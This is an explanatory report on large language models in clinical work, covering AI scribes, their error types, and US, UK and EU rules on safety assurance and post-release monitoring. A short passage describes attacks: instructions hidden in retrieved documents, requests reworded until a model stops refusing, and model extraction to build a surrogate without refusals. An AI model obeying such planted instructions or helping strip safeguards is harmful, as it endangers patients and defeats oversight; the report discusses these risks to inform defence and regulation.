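# Monitoring and safety assurance for large language models in clinical work, including protection against model copying

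## Language models in clinical work and how they fail

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Doctors, nurses and hospital administrators use them to draft visit notes, condense long records, answer patients' messages and look up treatments. The text ends up in a medical record or informs a decision about care, so a mistake in it can reach a patient. Hospitals therefore need evidence that a system is safe enough before they start using it, and a way to notice if that changes.

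The model gets its ability from training, in which a developer runs a very large amount of text through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and corrects the weights when the network's predictions are wrong. The finished model takes a prompt (instructions plus any text the user supplies) and continues it. This process does not check sentences against the facts about the patient, and a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one.

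A foundation model is a general-purpose language model that other firms build products on. They can adapt it to medicine by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as transcripts paired with notes that clinicians approved. They can also use retrieval, which adds information to the prompt without changing the weights. Software searches a collection of documents, such as a hospital's own guidelines, and inserts the relevant passages into the prompt before the model answers.

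A hospital can use a language model without holding its weights. Its software can send text through an API (application programming interface) to a model on another organisation's servers and get the reply back. Boston Children's Hospital does this, according to Alyx Arnett, chief editor of the trade magazine 24×7. Its "Internal GPT" runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, connects to OpenAI's models through an API and answers staff questions from the hospital's intranet and document libraries.

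Developers also give their models safety training, using harmful requests paired with suitable replies, often refusals, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. The tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same weights as the medical knowledge, and it can weaken when someone trains the model further or rewords the request.

Clinicians use a language model as part of a clinical LLM system, which also includes the prompts, retrieval, interface and record access. Changing any of these parts can change the output.

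### One consultation, from microphone to signature

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Meijer and de Jong (2026) described the one they use in the cardiology department of OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital, in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. It runs inside the record software of the US company Epic. The cardiologist asks the patient for consent and taps a phone, which is used only as a microphone.

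The first errors can enter here, because the recording captures only sound. It misses body language and visible distress, as *Beyond human ears*, a paper on the risks of AI scribes, points out. It also misses a patient pointing to the sore place without naming it. Only the people in the room can notice these omissions. Some clinicians have learned to compensate by saying aloud what they see, such as a rash on the right arm, according to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 30 users of a commercial scribe at the University of California, Irvine.

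Speech recognition then turns the audio into a transcript. At OLVG, the stomach drug pantoprazole was transcribed as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient reports no fun. Any reader would notice these errors, but a substitution that yields another real drug is much more dangerous. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) relayed a case from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, in which a scribe had replaced a prescribed drug with one of a similar name. A recording could show what the doctor said, but OLVG's system deletes the audio after a week.

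Next the language model converts the transcript into a note, which appears in the record 15 to 60 seconds after the audio upload. Transcription only has to reproduce the words accurately, but drafting a note involves deciding what is relevant and where it belongs. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, identifies this as the step that requires judgement. Access to the patient's chart lets the model match a spoken "diuretic" to the documented prescription, furosemide 20 mg once daily, but an outdated medication list can also introduce errors into the new note. Some of the Irvine clinicians were unsure what information their tool used beyond the conversation. Others complained that drafts overstated their certainty, presenting a diagnosis they had called possible as definite.

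Finally, the clinician reviews and edits the draft and, by signing it, takes responsibility for it. Meijer and de Jong once caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft, after a patient had described a history of cancer. They were used to signing junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but found this unsafe with machine drafts, where every line needs to be read. This reading uses some of the time saved, but they still measured about 30% less documentation time per visit.

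Once a clinician signs an AI scribe's note, the patient is the only other person who was at the visit and can check the note from memory. In a visit described by KFF Health News, a Pennsylvania doctor showed the patient the summary before the patient left, and she could read the note again on the hospital's portal. This check works only for patients who know to look. In polling for Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), nearly 90% of people with a recent appointment were unaware of any scribe, either because none was used or because nobody told them. Pharmacists and other doctors who read the note later may spot an implausible entry, but they can't compare it with what was said because they weren't there.

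### Other uses and current adoption

Scribes are the most visible application, but chart summaries and message drafting are also common. Chart summaries condense years of entries for a clinician about to see the patient. Message tools draft replies to questions patients send through a portal. Arnett reports that at Stanford Medicine Children's Health, the model drafts a reply from the message and parts of the chart, and the clinician edits it before sending. In an 11-month study, clinicians used the drafts for about 13% of messages in paediatrics and 18% in obstetrics.

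Staff can ask a model questions about anything from a drug dose to a hospital policy. This use overlaps with decision support, in which the system suggests a diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, asked several chatbots whether staff could place the return electrode used in electrosurgery over a patient's shoulder blade. Several answered yes, although that position can increase the risk of burns.

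The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives the best breakdown by task. The survey covered AI in general, so the figure for diagnosis probably includes tools that are not language models.

| Task | Physicians using AI for it, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
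| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patient messages | 9% | 19% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

72% of the physicians had at least one such use in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who did not know what their practice offered, so 72% is the better figure.

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic in June 2025 had adopted AI scribes. That count includes every hospital whose parent system had begun to install a scribe, so actual use was presumably lower. In the United Kingdom, *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 general practitioners (GPs) used scribes. GPs who used scribes did so in an average of 60% of consultations, according to Barts Charity's *4 in 10 GPs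 use AI scribes despite concerns* (2026). An August 2025 survey of 1,003 GPs, *Ambient AI in primary care*, had found that only 14% used them. The two samples differ, so the gap does not measure growth precisely, but sampling differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

Question answering has spread fastest. Monthly active users of OpenEvidence, a US service for clinicians, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, which summarises research in the journal *JAMA*. About 52% of the questions concerned clinical decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), which covers the same research, reports that between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty, and that three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence.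 The researchers counted questions and did not check the answers. The high share of out-of-field questions is still concerning, because clinicians are least likely to spot a wrong answer outside their own specialty.

### The ways they fail

Fabrication, which the technical literature usually calls hallucination, is output with no basis in the conversation or the record. One scribe in Stanciuc's report wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Staff in an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reported finding invented drug allergies and blood pressure readings.

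An omission leaves out something that matters. A patient in England was led to believe they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis, because a scribe had dropped the word "null" from a test result that read "null demyelination". Felix Busch, a radiologist at the Technical University of Munich, told Arnett that omissions worry him more than fabrications. If a summary of a scan leaves out a lung nodule, the remaining text is still coherent, so the reader has no reason to suspect a gap. Omissions may also be more common than fabrications. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues that found rates of 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations. Some errors are both. In the simulated medication histories of *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded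 a prawn allergy as "nil known", which omits the allergy and falsely states that none is known.

Wrong attribution assigns true information to the wrong person. Guo and colleagues heard of a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss chemotherapy orders for someone else, and the note included their discussion.

Advice can also be outdated, because the training text ends at some date and a retrieval library is only as current as its last revision. Suppose a hospital changes its first-choice antibiotic for pneumonia but leaves the old protocol in the document library. The system may then recommend the old drug and cite the hospital's own protocol. Busch warns that retrieval "can fail silently" in this way, and the citation makes the error more persuasive.

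Performance may be uneven across patient groups, and a good average accuracy can hide poor performance for one group. A patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that their appointment notes did not match what they had meant to say, and others feared the same would happen to people with regional accents or who speak English as a second language. The GPs in *Ambient AI in primary care* reported errors most often in consultations with several speakers (38%), complex histories (35%) and non-English encounters (31%). These are users' impressions, not measurements, but they are consistent with the patients' accounts.

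Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is a joint failure of person and machine. One patient, who was also a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary that the clinic had let through. The clinician may have skimmed the summary or never opened it, but either way the error reached the patient. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, therefore caution that human review is not foolproof. Because review is the main defence against every other error described here, its weakness raises the risk from all of them.

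Finally, the system can change without the hospital doing anything. A company that runs a model behind an API can replace it overnight, and the clinician's screen will look the same. The new version might write shorter notes and leave out negative findings such as "no chest pain", which doctors rely on to rule out disease. Because the hospital didn't choose the change, its staff have no obvious reason to retest the system. Francisco Rodriguez Campos of ECRI told Arnett that new versions do not always perform better than old ones.

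### Who can see what

Three parties usually share responsibility for a clinical LLM system. Typically, the model provider runs the foundation model, the product vendor sells the clinical product, and the hospital deploys it, though contracts and technical arrangements vary.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, training and version changes; queries and replies across many customers, where contracts permit | The full patient record, the clinician's edits, the patient's later course |
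| Product vendor | Its own prompts and retrieval; transcripts and drafts, where contracts permit; faults that recur across hospitals | The weights of a model it rents; most harm to patients |
| Deploying hospital | The record, the signed note, complaints and incidents, the patient's later course | Weights and training, the vendor's hidden prompts, other hospitals' problems, updates that nobody announces |

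One organization can hold more than one of these roles. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare now integrates with Epic (Bruce, 2026, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*), which makes OpenAI a product vendor as well as a model provider. Boston Children's built its own tool and so took on much of a vendor's work.

When the hospital, vendor and model provider are separate organizations, each may have only part of the explanation for a failure. If drafts start to mix up two drugs, the hospital may know of a patient who took the wrong one, the vendor may have similar complaints from elsewhere, and only the provider may know that the model changed the week before. Busch advises hospitals to ask vendors whether they retain patient data and announce updates, and whether the hospital can keep the model version fixed and test or reverse a change. Joyce and colleagues say hospitals should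 require vendors to highlight any version change that may affect safety. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, report that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors.

### Accidents and attacks

The failures above can happen without anyone intending harm. In a deliberate attack, someone chooses inputs to make the system misbehave or to take something from it. An attacker might hide an instruction in a document that the system will retrieve and add to the prompt, or reword a dangerous request until the model stops refusing. Random checks of ordinary use can reveal accidental errors because these recur among ordinary cases, but such checks are a poor defence against someone who can make each query look routine.

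Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it and training another model on the answers. The copy, called a surrogate, may reproduce much of the original's medical ability without its learned refusals.

The provider or vendor that answers the queries may notice the copying while it happens. A hospital sees at most the queries that pass through its own accounts. Once the copy exists, it runs on the copier's own machines, so its answers don't appear in the provider's, vendor's or hospital's logs.

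## United States rules on clinical language models

In the United States, the rules for a clinical LLM system depend mainly on what its maker intends it to do. If the software counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence before release, and the maker has continuing duties afterwards. Many of the systems hospitals now use, including most AI scribes, probably don't count as medical devices. For those systems, hospitals must follow a mix of Medicare, anti-discrimination and state rules, hardly any of which require anyone to measure how often a system is wrong.

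### When software becomes a medical device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device largely by whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. A general chatbot doesn't become a device merely because a doctor can ask it about chest pain. The test applies to each function separately, so one product can have both device and non-device functions.

Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The act removed several kinds of software, including software for hospital administration and some kinds of decision support for clinicians. A decision-support function escapes the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

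1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from general sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
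4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The third criterion rules out software that advises patients directly. The fourth is the hardest for a language model to meet. A conventional program can display the rule it applied, but a language model's explanation is itself generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. A vendor can help by showing the retrieved guideline passage next to the recommendation, so the clinician has something to check. The clinician also needs time to check it, so the FDA considers that software for urgent decisions, such as whether to give a clot-dissolving drug during a stroke, fails this criterion.

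The FDA explains how it reads these criteria in guidance, which does not bind companies or courts. In its 2022 guidance, the agency read the third criterion to mean that software should offer a clinician options, so a tool that named one specific treatment failed. Since January 2026, the FDA has exercised enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against it. The agency could reverse this policy without a new law. The maker makes the initial judgement that only one option is appropriate, and the FDA does not check it before release.

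Applying the criteria to three tools shows where the boundaries lie.

A scribe that only records what people said does not diagnose or treat anything, so vendors generally regard it as documentation software. Its microphone does not change this, because it captures words and does not measure the patient's body. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, likewise concludes that a scribe is possibly not a device. An added feature that listens for signs of depression in the patient's voice would fail the first criterion, and one that suggests a diagnosis nobody mentioned would have to pass the decision-support test on its own. In *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises makers of documentation tools that also generate clinical content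 to reconsider whether they are really exempt. The classification depends on intended purpose, and the harm an error could do does not settle it, so the scribe that dropped "null" from a test result would still be documentation software.

A drug-interaction adviser can qualify as exempt decision support. For example, it might read a medication list, warn a doctor that a common antibiotic raises the bleeding risk from warfarin, show the relevant passage of the drug label, and suggest either another antibiotic or closer blood monitoring. This adviser uses no image or signal, it advises a professional, and the doctor can check the source. The same adviser in a patient app would fail the third criterion, which requires that the software support a health care professional.

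Whether a tool that recommends a single treatment could benefit from the 2026 policy depends on the disease. A tool that recommends penicillin for syphilis in pregnancy could benefit, because penicillin is the only recommended treatment, but a tool that picks one blood-pressure drug when several would be reasonable could not. The policy is therefore awkward to apply to a system that answers open-ended questions, because both situations will arise with the same product, perhaps within one conversation.

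Software that still counts as a device usually needs FDA authorisation before sale unless it falls into a low-risk exempt category. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most took the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Few language-model products have an obvious predecessor, but Innolitics cites one clearance, granted to a company called UpDoc in December 2025. UpDoc's product is conversational, but it follows a fixed protocol internally and works under a clinician's supervision.

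### What a device maker must do after release

Device makers must report a death or serious injury to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that their device may have caused or contributed to it. The same limit applies to malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The limit falls to five working days when the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker.

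Device reporting works only if someone connects the harm to the software. If a summary omits a blood thinner and the patient bleeds after a procedure, staff may record a prescribing or planning error because a clinician made the final decision, and nobody will file a device report unless someone checks the summary.

Makers must also run a quality system with documented procedures for design, testing, complaints and corrective action. The FDA's revised quality rule took effect in February 2026 and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, identified a weakness in how the rule fits language models. After release, makers must repeat verification when they change the design, but a generative system's performance can drift without any discrete change on their part.

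A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get FDA authorisation in advance for certain future changes that would ordinarily require a new submission. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will test and introduce each one, and assesses the risks. For example, a maker might plan to retrain its speech recognition on more regional accents and commit to releasing the update only if accuracy does not fall for any group. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules. The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

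These plans suit changes that the maker controls but are a poor fit when a model provider replaces the foundation model without telling the vendor.

### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA took up these problems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper it released on 18 August 2026. The agency asked 26 questions and accepted comments until 19 October. The paper is not draft or final guidance. It changes no policy, sets no expectations for future submissions, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Covington's lawyers warn that formal policy could be months or years away. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the FDA published an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years later.

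The paper starts with risk, which the FDA would assess on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, and Crowell & Moring list its four positions:

- **Non-directive information**, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack.
- **Action-directing information**, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care.
- **Action under a clinician's supervision.**
- **Fully autonomous action.**

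The second axis is how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash would rank low, while advice on adjusting insulin would rank high, even though both are only information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

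The FDA would judge an output by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive answer less directive. It would also assess whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions. Functions for patients might rank as higher risk because patients are less able to spot an error. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency raises a similar question about generalists who use a tool outside their specialty. This matters because many of the questions clinicians ask OpenEvidence are outside their own field.

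Lenz compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in standard device risk management. As software becomes more autonomous, people have fewer chances to catch its errors, so harm becomes more likely. The comparison is useful, but it depends on effective supervision. If clinicians approve outputs without reading them, a supervised system may be nearly as risky as an autonomous one. Covington's lawyers add that the FDA does not explain how the grid relates to its existing device classes or how much evidence each region would require.

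The FDA borrows from medical licensing for evaluation before release. Examiners can't test a doctor on every possible case, so they test a range of competencies and then observe supervised practice. The software equivalent would begin with benchmarking, running many standardised tests outside patient care. Innolitics lists the ten elements, from which the FDA would select according to a device's use and risk.

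| Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising and escalating emergencies | Delay, false reassurance, sending too few or too many people to urgent care |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and hidden instructions; needless refusals also count as failures |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions |
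| Gathering and analysing information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation and measurement | Dosing by weight or kidney function, unit conversion, implausible values |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language, automation bias |
| Robustness | Consistency across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| Performance across groups | Differences by demographics, dialect, accent and literacy |
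| Agentic conduct | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human approval before irreversible steps |

The maker would test the final product as users will encounter it, not just the foundation model, and would set the methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, including any LLM judge, would have to be independent of both the maker and the model developer. The FDA is wary of public benchmarks because their questions may already be in a model's training data.

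Lenz doubts that the new vocabulary adds much, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe the verification and validation that device makers already do. A benchmark score means little until the requirements behind the pass mark are defined, and her more important objection is that the FDA does not explain how a maker should define them when the same question can have many acceptable answers.

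The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check performance under more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. Retrospective evaluation on real patient inputs.
2. Shadow deployment, which runs the system on live cases while hiding its outputs from those giving care.
3. Simulated visits with trained actors as patients.
4. Review of real cases by clinicians.
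5. A prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Where no single answer is correct, makers could compare the system with the consensus of a clinician panel or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards are quite different, because a panel that confers will probably make fewer mistakes than a typical doctor working alone. The FDA also asks how large the samples should be.

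The FDA describes three ways to monitor a tool after its release. The maker could periodically repeat the benchmarks and compare the scores with preset thresholds. Independent clinicians could review a sample of real inputs and outputs. The maker could watch for drift caused by changes in patients, data or the underlying model. Each method would catch different problems. Repeating the benchmarks could reveal that a provider had changed the model, but only a review of real cases could show that clinicians had begun using the tool for something the benchmarks don't cover.

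Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering a range of controls for changes, from internal documentation to authorisation before the change goes live. For products built on someone else's foundation model, the agency suggests a voluntary master file. The model developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model's architecture, training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates, and product makers could refer to the file in their own applications. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that this resembles existing practice for drugs, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA its ingredients without disclosing them to the drug company that uses the capsule.

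A master file would give the regulator information about the model, but the hospital would still know only what the vendor chose to disclose. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The file also would not authorise the model for any use.

### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before release

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards.

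Innolitics argues for relying less on studies before release and more on monitoring afterwards. A study before release tests one version of the software on one population, months before anyone uses it, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers the patients and versions in actual use and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells the engineering and regulatory work that such monitoring would require, so it has a financial interest in this argument. But it is right about versions, because a large trial of one model is weak evidence about the model that replaces it six months later.

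Innolitics also argues that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. If so, the public would give up pre-release evidence in return for monitoring it would have got regardless. That exchange makes sense only if the FDA can require more monitoring than companies would do voluntarily, and can act on the results.

Random review is also a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 outputs, and clinicians review a random 500 outputs a month. They have about a 5% chance of seeing such an error each month, and will take 20 months on average to find the first. If the system produces 100,000 outputs a month, it will have made about 200 dangerous errors by then. Complaints might reveal the problem sooner, but omissions often prompt none. Testing before release has the same statistical weakness, although it exposes no patients to the errors.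 A test of 3,000 cases with no dangerous errors can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,000.

Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority. She points out that the FDA has endorsed the same trade in earlier guidance for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. Before the paper appeared, the National Health Council argued that strong monitoring requirements must accompany any regulatory flexibility meant to speed up adoption.

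The trade therefore looks reasonable for functions that clinicians can easily check and whose errors do limited, reversible harm. It looks poor where one wrong answer could kill, because monitoring would reveal the danger only after patients had died.

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI*. One dispute is over who should be responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of these devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The FDA leans the same way. MedTech Dive reports that monitoring would be the manufacturer's responsibility, with possible roles for clinicians, institutions and payers. Manufacturers know the software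 best, but a rule that makes them responsible would also have to give them access to hospitals' patient data.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the FDA's two axes, risk and competency, in principle but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Otherwise, it argues, similar products could receive different treatment, and companies might design around category boundaries instead of reducing risk. It also opposes treating a function as riskier simply because patients use it. And it wants makers to test performance on specific tasks, because "competency" could imply that a system has general, human-like ability. Some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. States license doctors, so a federal "competency" test for software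 invites that challenge. Task-specific tests would avoid some of that challenge but would leave gaps for a product that accepts any question.

The argument over whether new rules are needed at all is older. Healthcare Dive reported that when the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in use, patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should do the monitoring, and device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, had found a similar split between AdvaMed, a device industry lobby that considered the FDA's powers sufficient, and the American College of Radiology, which wanted updated pathways. The gap that Lenz identified in the quality rule supports the radiologists' case for updating them.

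### Binding duties where no device rule applies

None of the FDA's proposals would apply to an AI scribe that is not a medical device. A hospital that uses one still has legal duties, but most of them predate language models.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, sets conditions that participating hospitals must meet. Entries in the medical record must be accurate and complete, and the responsible person must authenticate them, so a clinician who signs a false AI draft is authenticating an inaccurate entry. Hospitals must also track adverse events and run a quality-improvement programme. These conditions don't mention language models, and a hospital can comply without calculating its AI scribe's error rate. Federal privacy law governs what patient information a vendor may receive and how the vendor must protect it.

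Under a 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule, health organisations that receive federal funds must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use variables such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. This requirement has applied since May 2025. It covers tools that inform clinical decisions, so it probably does not cover an AI scribe that only documents them, even if the scribe makes more errors with some accents than others.

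Federal health-IT rules apply to software developers who want government certification for their record systems. Since January 2025, developers whose certified systems include predictive decision support have had to give users information about its intended use, training data, validity, fairness and maintenance. A language model that produces recommendations can fall under this rule, but a separate product bought from another vendor generally does not. In December 2025 the federal health-IT office proposed removing these requirements as part of a deregulatory package. Hospitals should check whether the removal is final before relying on this information. They can write the same disclosures into their contracts either way.

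State laws concentrate on telling patients about AI and keeping a professional involved.

| State | Start | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Messages to patients about clinical matters that generative AI produces must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them |
| Illinois | August 2025 | AI may not provide therapy; therapists need written consent before using AI with a recorded or transcribed session |
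| Texas | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations must tell patients and review the records it creates |
| Texas | January 2026 | Providers must disclose the use of AI in a patient's care by the date of treatment, or as soon as practicable in an emergency |

Under the California law, the draft replies at Stanford Medicine Children's Health would not need a notice, because clinicians edit them before sending. The exemption assumes that clinicians really review the drafts, which automation bias makes doubtful. Recording laws also affect scribes. California, Florida, Pennsylvania and some other states require everyone in a confidential conversation, including an accompanying relative, to consent before anyone records it.

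Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on high-risk AI, including AI used in health care decisions, but later postponed its start to June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so hospitals must keep following these laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

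### Voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI

The Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The document covers AI tools whether or not they are medical devices. The two organizations ask hospitals to set up AI governance, protect data, be open with patients, assess risk and bias, train staff, monitor quality and report safety events confidentially.

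Its advice on monitoring fills some of the gap that the binding rules leave. Under this advice, hospitals should check a tool's performance in their own setting before and after introducing it, with more effort for tools closer to patient care, and report problems to the vendor. Confidential reporting could also help hospitals learn about faults that others have already found.

The Joint Commission did not make the document an accreditation standard, so a hospital can currently keep its accreditation without measuring the errors of an AI scribe it installs. The Commission planned only a voluntary certification to go with the document. Medicare accepts accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets the program's conditions, so most US hospitals would have a strong financial reason to comply if the Commission later turned the monitoring advice into a standard.

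## United Kingdom and European Union rules

England requires some of what the Joint Commission only recommends. Before a hospital starts using an ambient scribe, it must record how the scribe could harm patients and why the remaining risk is acceptable, even if the scribe is not a medical device. The European Union has no such rule for ordinary hospital software, but its medical device rules cover software giving clinical advice that would be exempt in the United States.

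### When a scribe is a device in Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. It applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. As in the United States, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The MHRA determines that purpose from the labelling, instructions and advertising.

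NHS England told hospitals in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* that a scribe producing only a transcript was probably not a medical device, but that one using generative AI to summarise probably was. On 29 July 2026, the MHRA took the opposite view of summaries in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. It reasoned that producing a summary of a meeting between clinical experts is still documentation, even though the summary may help someone make a decision. A scribe therefore stays outside device law if a clinician reviews the result and its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters, fill in structured lists or suggest codes for conditions that someone named aloud.

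Four of the MHRA's nine worked examples are medical devices. The first offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses, and counts as a device despite its disclaimer. The second orders follow-up tests without asking a clinician, and the third proposes diagnoses from dictation and test results. The fourth is an ordinary summarising scribe that counts as a device only because its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis.

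Most scribes that count as devices will fall into Class I or Class IIa. Class IIa includes software that supplies decisive information for a diagnosis, such as the probability of a disease when clinicians are meant to rely on it. An independent approved body must certify a Class IIa product, whereas the maker of a Class I product declares its own compliance and registers the product with the MHRA. Since June 2025, makers in both classes have had to run a postmarket surveillance plan. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days if a patient dies or deteriorates seriously and unexpectedly, or within 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health.

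The July guidance drew immediate criticism. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, it dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who objected that doctors would have to judge products' accuracy without training to do so. The Royal College of Physicians argued in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that scribes select what is important enough to include, so a summary that informs treatment is hard to distinguish from decision support. The college also expects that more of the responsibility for errors will fall on clinicians and on trusts, the NHS organisations that run hospitals.

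The college is right that leaving something out can be a clinical judgement. But Class I status would have added little checking before release, because makers of Class I devices assess their own products. The bigger loss is in monitoring after release, because the maker of a non-device scribe has no duty under device law to look for faults or report serious incidents. The MHRA may therefore never learn that the same error is recurring at several hospitals.

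### Safety documents and who signs them

Two NHS standards fill part of this gap. They are mandatory in England under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 and cover health IT whether or not it counts as a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. Both require a clinical risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The hazard log lists the ways the system could harm a patient and the controls against each one. The safety case report presents the argument, based on that evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Each organisation also needs a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management.

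| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 plan, hazard log and safety case | Maker | The maker's Clinical Safety Officer; senior management authorises release |
| DCB0160 plan, hazard log and safety case | Hospital | The hospital's Clinical Safety Officer; senior management authorises use |
| Data protection impact assessment | Hospital | The hospital, after advice from its data protection officer |
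| Declaration of conformity (devices only) | Maker | The maker; an approved body must first certify Class IIa and above |

The hospital can't just adopt the maker's safety case, because only the hospital can assess whether the maker's controls work in its own departments. It has to record that assessment in its own hazard log. For example, the maker's log might list misheard drug names as a hazard and clinician review as the control. That control may work in a quiet outpatient clinic but fail in an emergency department where doctors sign notes between patients.

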